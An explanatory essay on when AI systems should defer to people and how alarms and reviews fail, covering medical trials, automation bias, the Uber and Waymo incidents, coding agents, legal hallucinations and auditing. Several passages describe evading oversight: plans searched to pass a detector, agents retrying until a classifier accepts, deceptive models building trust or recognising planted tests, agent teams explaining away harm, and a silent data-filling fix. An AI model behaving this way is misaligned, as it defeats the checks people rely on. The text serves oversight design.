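An imperfect alarm still provides evidence, but how much depends on how the plans were selected. Suppose 10% of proposed plans are bad, and the detector misses 1% of bad plans and flags 1% of good ones. If nobody has selected the plans to pass, a plan that sets off no alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being bad, and a flagged plan has a 92% chance. If each bad plan was instead chosen to pass the detector, through a hidden search over 1,000 candidates, a plan that sets off no alarm still has a 10% chance of being bad, the same as before the check, and nearly all the remaining alarms are false.

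Operators therefore have good reason to investigate alarms, which can expose honest mistakes, clumsy attacks and the failed attempts of an optimizer that hasn't yet found a way past them. They have much less reason to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety when something may have been searching for ways to avoid triggering one.

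## Trials of handing flagged cases to people

Investigating an alarm helps only if the investigator decides the case better than the system would have. Chow's rule doesn't account for this, so later researchers made the decision to hand over a case depend on how well the recipient would handle it. Others have measured how doctors, volunteers and AI agents respond to the cases and warnings they receive, and the results are often worse than designers assume.

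### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named this approach learning to defer. Ordinary training for abstention applies a fixed penalty to each refusal. The paper replaced that penalty with the loss from the decision a person would make on the same case. In its example, a program detects melanoma but often misjudges tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at judging these tumours, the program should give its own answer despite its uncertainty.

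Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. The system should defer on case x if

max P(y | x) ≤ P(person is right | x), with the maximum taken over all answers y.

A threshold on the system's own confidence uses only the left side. Here is an invented example with 1,000 skin lesions, where the doctor has time to examine 200:

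| Type of lesion | Cases | Program right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 600 | 95% | 90% |
| Tumour without pigment | 200 | 65% | 55% |
| Scaly patch | 200 | 80% | 95% |

Working alone, the program makes 30 + 70 + 40 = 140 errors. If it hands over the cases where its confidence is lowest, the doctor receives the tumours without pigment and gets 90 of them wrong, which raises the total to 160. If it hands over the scaly patches instead, which takes the same amount of the doctor's time, the total falls to 110.

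A designer could train the program first and estimate the doctor's accuracy afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the capacity of a simple model. If the doctor is always right about one large group of patients, the model should concentrate on everyone else, but a model trained alone will try to fit both groups and may do badly on each. They instead treat "defer" as an extra answer and train the model with the loss

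−log p(y) − m × log p(defer),

where y is the right answer and m is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, the model can reduce its loss only by learning the answer. When the person was right, it can also do so by deferring. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes this loss on average will follow the best possible rule.

The method needs examples of the person's decisions on cases with known answers. It also assumes that the person will decide deferred cases the same way they decided the examples.

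### Deferral in medical screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied the idea to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). Their system, CoDoC, leaves the diagnostic program unchanged and uses only the program's confidence score. It learns from past cases at which scores clinicians judged better than the program, and hands new cases with those scores to clinicians.

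CoDoC was tested on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. It detected cancers as well as this process did, with 25% fewer false positives, and reduced readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and deferral added almost nothing. To check whether CoDoC was at fault, the researchers fitted a very flexible deferral rule, based on the confidence score, directly to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on either program.

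The study combined the programs' scores with decisions that clinicians had already made, so no clinician received a deferred case. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a related approach. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive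 and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would go undetected and appear between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of these cancers up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the standard group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes an 18% increase.

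Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This comparison may overstate the benefit of AI. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other had 355. Some of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years without screening, though chance may also have contributed. Finding them early could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, and the trial has not measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

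MASAI is strong evidence that AI can help direct radiologists' attention, but it does not separate the effect of sorting from that of highlighting. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the program never made the final decision. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce cancer detection. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

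### How people respond to wrong advice and false alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

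A missing warning can apparently mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when the readers worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

Training does not necessarily prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the effect. The tendency is also not specific to machines. In a further experiment, wrong advice did similar harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

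These experiments included far more AI errors than a deployed system would normally make, so the size of the effect is hard to apply to hospitals, where readers may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one. Such a long run could reduce their vigilance further. Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions after an initial run of only ten correct ones, but the experiment did not test whether a longer run would have made them more trusting.

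Budzyń and colleagues found a possible sign of declining vigilance or skill among 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, these doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

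Frequent false alarms create the opposite risk, known as alarm fatigue, that people will start ignoring the system. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

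That study measured how accurate the alerts were, not how staff responded to them, so it shows the conditions for alarm fatigue but not alarm fatigue itself. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. If, for example, staff acted on only 60% of its alerts, regardless of which were true, the alerts would lead to action in about 20% of sepsis cases. A designer cannot calculate this figure from the detector's error rates alone, because it also depends on how often staff act on alerts.

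### Telling people that the AI deferred

Telling people that an AI system has deferred to them can change their decision. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose only photographs on which an AI system had deferred, and made sure its guess was right for exactly half of them. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's guess, and some with both.

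People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that this message made people concentrate harder. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy on average. Compared with no message, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so its correct guesses could improve accuracy less.

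Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less favourable result among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They first worked without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see all the AI's predictions or to see a version that withheld its wrong ones and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. To imitate an imperfect system, they made about 11% of the withheld predictions correct ones. For the conditions on which the AI would defer, the results were:

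| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Compared with working without AI, the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy was not. Missed treatments may be the more harmful error for these patients.

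Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

A simulation like CoDoC's would have used the clinicians' decisions without AI to predict how they would handle deferred cases. Here, it would have predicted that they would miss 31% of needed treatments instead of 42%.

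The mix of deferred cases can also affect how accurately people judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of cases from the rarer class. In its user study, an unbalanced mix could make people less accurate on the class they saw most often. One possible reason is that a long run of the same answer makes people doubt themselves and change some of their answers.

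### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent may also hand a problem to another AI agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager and eight programmers all ran the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

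The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents generally built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on the other task.

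The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did and noticed harm less often. When teams did notice harm, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

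Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points. This drop may overstate the role of these behaviours, because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

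Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. This combination closed the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below single agents on the news task. The safety lead alone often helped, though not with every model.

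The study covered only Claude models, and its agents had to look for problems rather than respond to an alarm. But it suggests that an alarm sent to a whole team may go unanswered unless one member has the duty and the authority to act on it.

### Work that the reviewer cannot judge

In the medical and photograph studies, researchers could compare people's decisions with a known answer, such as a biopsy result, a review of medical records or the consensus of several volunteers. There may be no such answer for a very long program or for a plan whose effects will take years to appear. Without one, nobody can measure how often the reviewer is right, and a system has no examples of the reviewer's successes and failures from which to learn when to defer.

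People may also find a case hard for the same reason the AI does. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people who did not see the AI's guess correctly judged only 50.5% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, no better than chance. Handing those cases to people took extra human effort and barely improved accuracy.

Access to a stronger system does not necessarily solve this. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a highlighted area quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but it shows that people can fail to benefit from advice better than their own judgment.

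The AI systems in these trials also did not choose their errors to get past the reviewer. Preference training can favour errors that reviewers miss, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary errors may greatly overstate their accuracy on these.

With learning to defer, people also see fewer cases as AI systems improve. Radiologists could hardly improve the results of the two best tuberculosis programs, so a rule that compares past accuracy would rarely refer cases to radiologists. That is sensible if all the programs' mistakes are unintentional. But a deceptive model could build up an excellent record and then give a harmful answer, and the same rule would leave that decision to the model.

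## Records from deployed cars, coding agents and chatbots

Researchers running an experiment decide when an alarm sounds and make sure somebody is there to respond, but in everyday use the alarm may come too late or reach people too busy to answer it. Accident reports, usage data and court records contain examples of both. They also include failures that raised no alarm, but only those that somebody eventually noticed.

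### An alarm withheld in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian:

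| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
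| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore predicted until the last moment that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, when she was crossing the road.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases, Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. The car gave no alert during that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. When the second was up, the software could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and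 planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The driver had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

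Warning the driver a second earlier might not have been enough, since earlier in the trip she had taken control 3 seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. To warn her in time, the system would have had to use its changing classifications, which began 5.2 seconds before impact. These were a sign of uncertainty, much like a language model's conflicting answers to a repeated question. But the system may also reclassify harmless objects, and if it does so often, drivers might learn to ignore the warnings.

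The car, a modified Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of the variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available while its own software was driving.

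### Requests for help that outran the staff

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests led to delays, which added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

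After a public hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

A shortage of staff can produce long delays. Suppose ten remote workers each answer one request a minute. They can handle 8 requests a minute, but if a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another hour. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, but in a backlog each request also lengthens the wait for those behind it.

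The stalled cars also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff would have overruled the car, which Waymo's account does not include. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.

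### When coding agents stop to ask

A coding agent that stops to ask a question usually does less harm than a stopped car, which can block an ambulance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks became harder, but its questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

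This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure. However, Anthropic warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Many of its stops also had little to do with doubt about its work. About 35% offered the user a choice of approaches and 12% requested missing passwords or access, while 13% clarified a vague or incomplete request. In 32% of interruptions by users, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. Perhaps the agent should have asked in some of those cases.

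Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though automation bias could also explain some of the extra trust. In data from customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

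Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. The data come from a single company and end in early 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.

Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its Auto-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. In this mode, a classifier blocks risky actions and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting the user. But an agent that tries again is also searching for an action that the classifier will accept, so a run of blocked attempts may be worth reporting even if the last one passes.

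These figures exclude code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to calculate the average wait in its emergency department, and the agent's program crashes because 100 of the 1,000 records have no end time. The agent stops the crashes by entering a wait of zero for those records. If the other 900 patients waited an hour on average, the program reports an average of 54 minutes. The fix turns a loud failure into a silent one, and a user who sees the program finish has no reason to interrupt.

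Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to check because people can run it and see whether it works. But running it exposes a mistake only if the tests cover that mistake. The hospital's program would pass a test that only checks whether it produces a number, while a test on a few records with a known average could reveal the error.

### Invented citations and outdated answers

Invented legal citations are among the better documented chatbot failures because anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced false material. It normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, so it omits errors that no court addressed.

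Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider the total very large.

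The fall may be real, but the latest figures are probably too low. Subtracting the later quarters from the November total leaves about 1,400 cases from before April. The whole database held that many in early May, including dozens from April. Charlotin must therefore have added many cases well after the courts decided them, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise as he adds more.

The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's February observation that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. A search quickly exposes an invented case, but someone has to read the real case to catch a misstatement. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds arguments that subtly hurt the client. These might contain no false statement for an opponent or a judge to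 find.

Some errors have got past the people who were supposed to catch them. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin's database attributes AI use in that case to both the prosecutor and the judge. These errors came to light because a higher court reviewed the decisions, but many decisions are never reviewed that way.

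A similar British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 entries in October 2026. Of these, 64% fall into a category made up mainly of people representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors, which would require knowing how many filings each group made with AI.

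For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and compared the responses with answers its staff had prepared. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the responses were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

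A model may give the same outdated answer every day, which repeated questions alone would not reveal, so Full Fact also needed its prepared answers. The charity chose its questions for their public importance, so the results do not give an error rate for everything people ask.

### Telling users about a weaker model

A chatbot may also be designed to give worse answers to some requests. Anthropic runs automated safety checks on every request to Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the checks as deliberately conservative and lists three areas in which they block requests: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. A blocked request may go to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 as that model and says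 users can see that the switch has happened.

The notice makes the fallback loud, because a user who receives a poor answer knows that a weaker model wrote it and can look elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the answer is correct. *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, by exploringchatgpt, repeats Anthropic's figure that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions. Few users are likely to be planning an attack, so most flagged requests are probably harmless. Anthropic acknowledges the false alarms and says it is working to reduce them.

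Anthropic originally meant Fable 5 to limit its own effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to this safeguard, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safeguards. A researcher who received weak advice on training a model could not have known whether it was Fable 5's best attempt.

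After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison quotes its announcement that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that software developers using the model would receive a reason for each refusal. With a visible safeguard, attackers can see which attempts failed and more easily search for one that passes. But a hidden safeguard also misleads every harmless user it flags by mistake, and those users can't report an error they don't know about.

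### Estimating what nobody noticed

A silent failure enters the record only when someone notices it. If courts noticed half of all filings with invented material in the first quarter of 2026, the 462 recorded cases would represent 924 filings. If there were also 924 such filings in the third quarter, but courts noticed only about 41% of them, that would produce the 376 cases recorded that quarter. The counts alone therefore don't show whether the fall in recorded cases came from fewer errors, less detection or both.

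One remedy is to check outputs even when no one has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and the paper conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. An audit this large was possible because a computer can check whether a reference exists. Checking whether a cited paper supports the claim would take far more work.

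When checking every output is impractical, an auditor can examine a random sample, which should include outputs the system didn't flag. Suppose a system produces 100,000 answers and flags 1,000 of them, of which 300 prove to be wrong, so its records contain 300 failures. An auditor then checks 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged answers at random and finds 10 errors, or 0.5%. That implies about 495 silent failures, so the detector caught only about 38% of all errors (300 out of 795). Because the sample contained so few errors, the true number of silent failures could plausibly be from about 240 to 910.

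Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. If an auditor finds no errors in n random cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore rules out rates above about 1%, but ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. For a car, an auditor could instead search the logs from earlier drives for warning signs that are more common than crashes, such as objects whose classification keeps changing. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

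An operator can test its reviewers or detectors by adding cases with known errors to the normal workload and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and find 200 real ones, there are probably about 250 real errors in total. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. For example, a law firm that planted citations to invented cases would overestimate how well its reviewers spot misstatements of real cases, which are harder to catch.

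Planted cases are also a weaker test of a deceptive model, which might recognise them and behave well. A random audit would be harder to evade if the auditor chose the sample after the model had done its work. If auditors check 1% of outputs and a model misbehaves in 100 of them, the auditors have a 63% chance of checking at least one of those 100. They would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.
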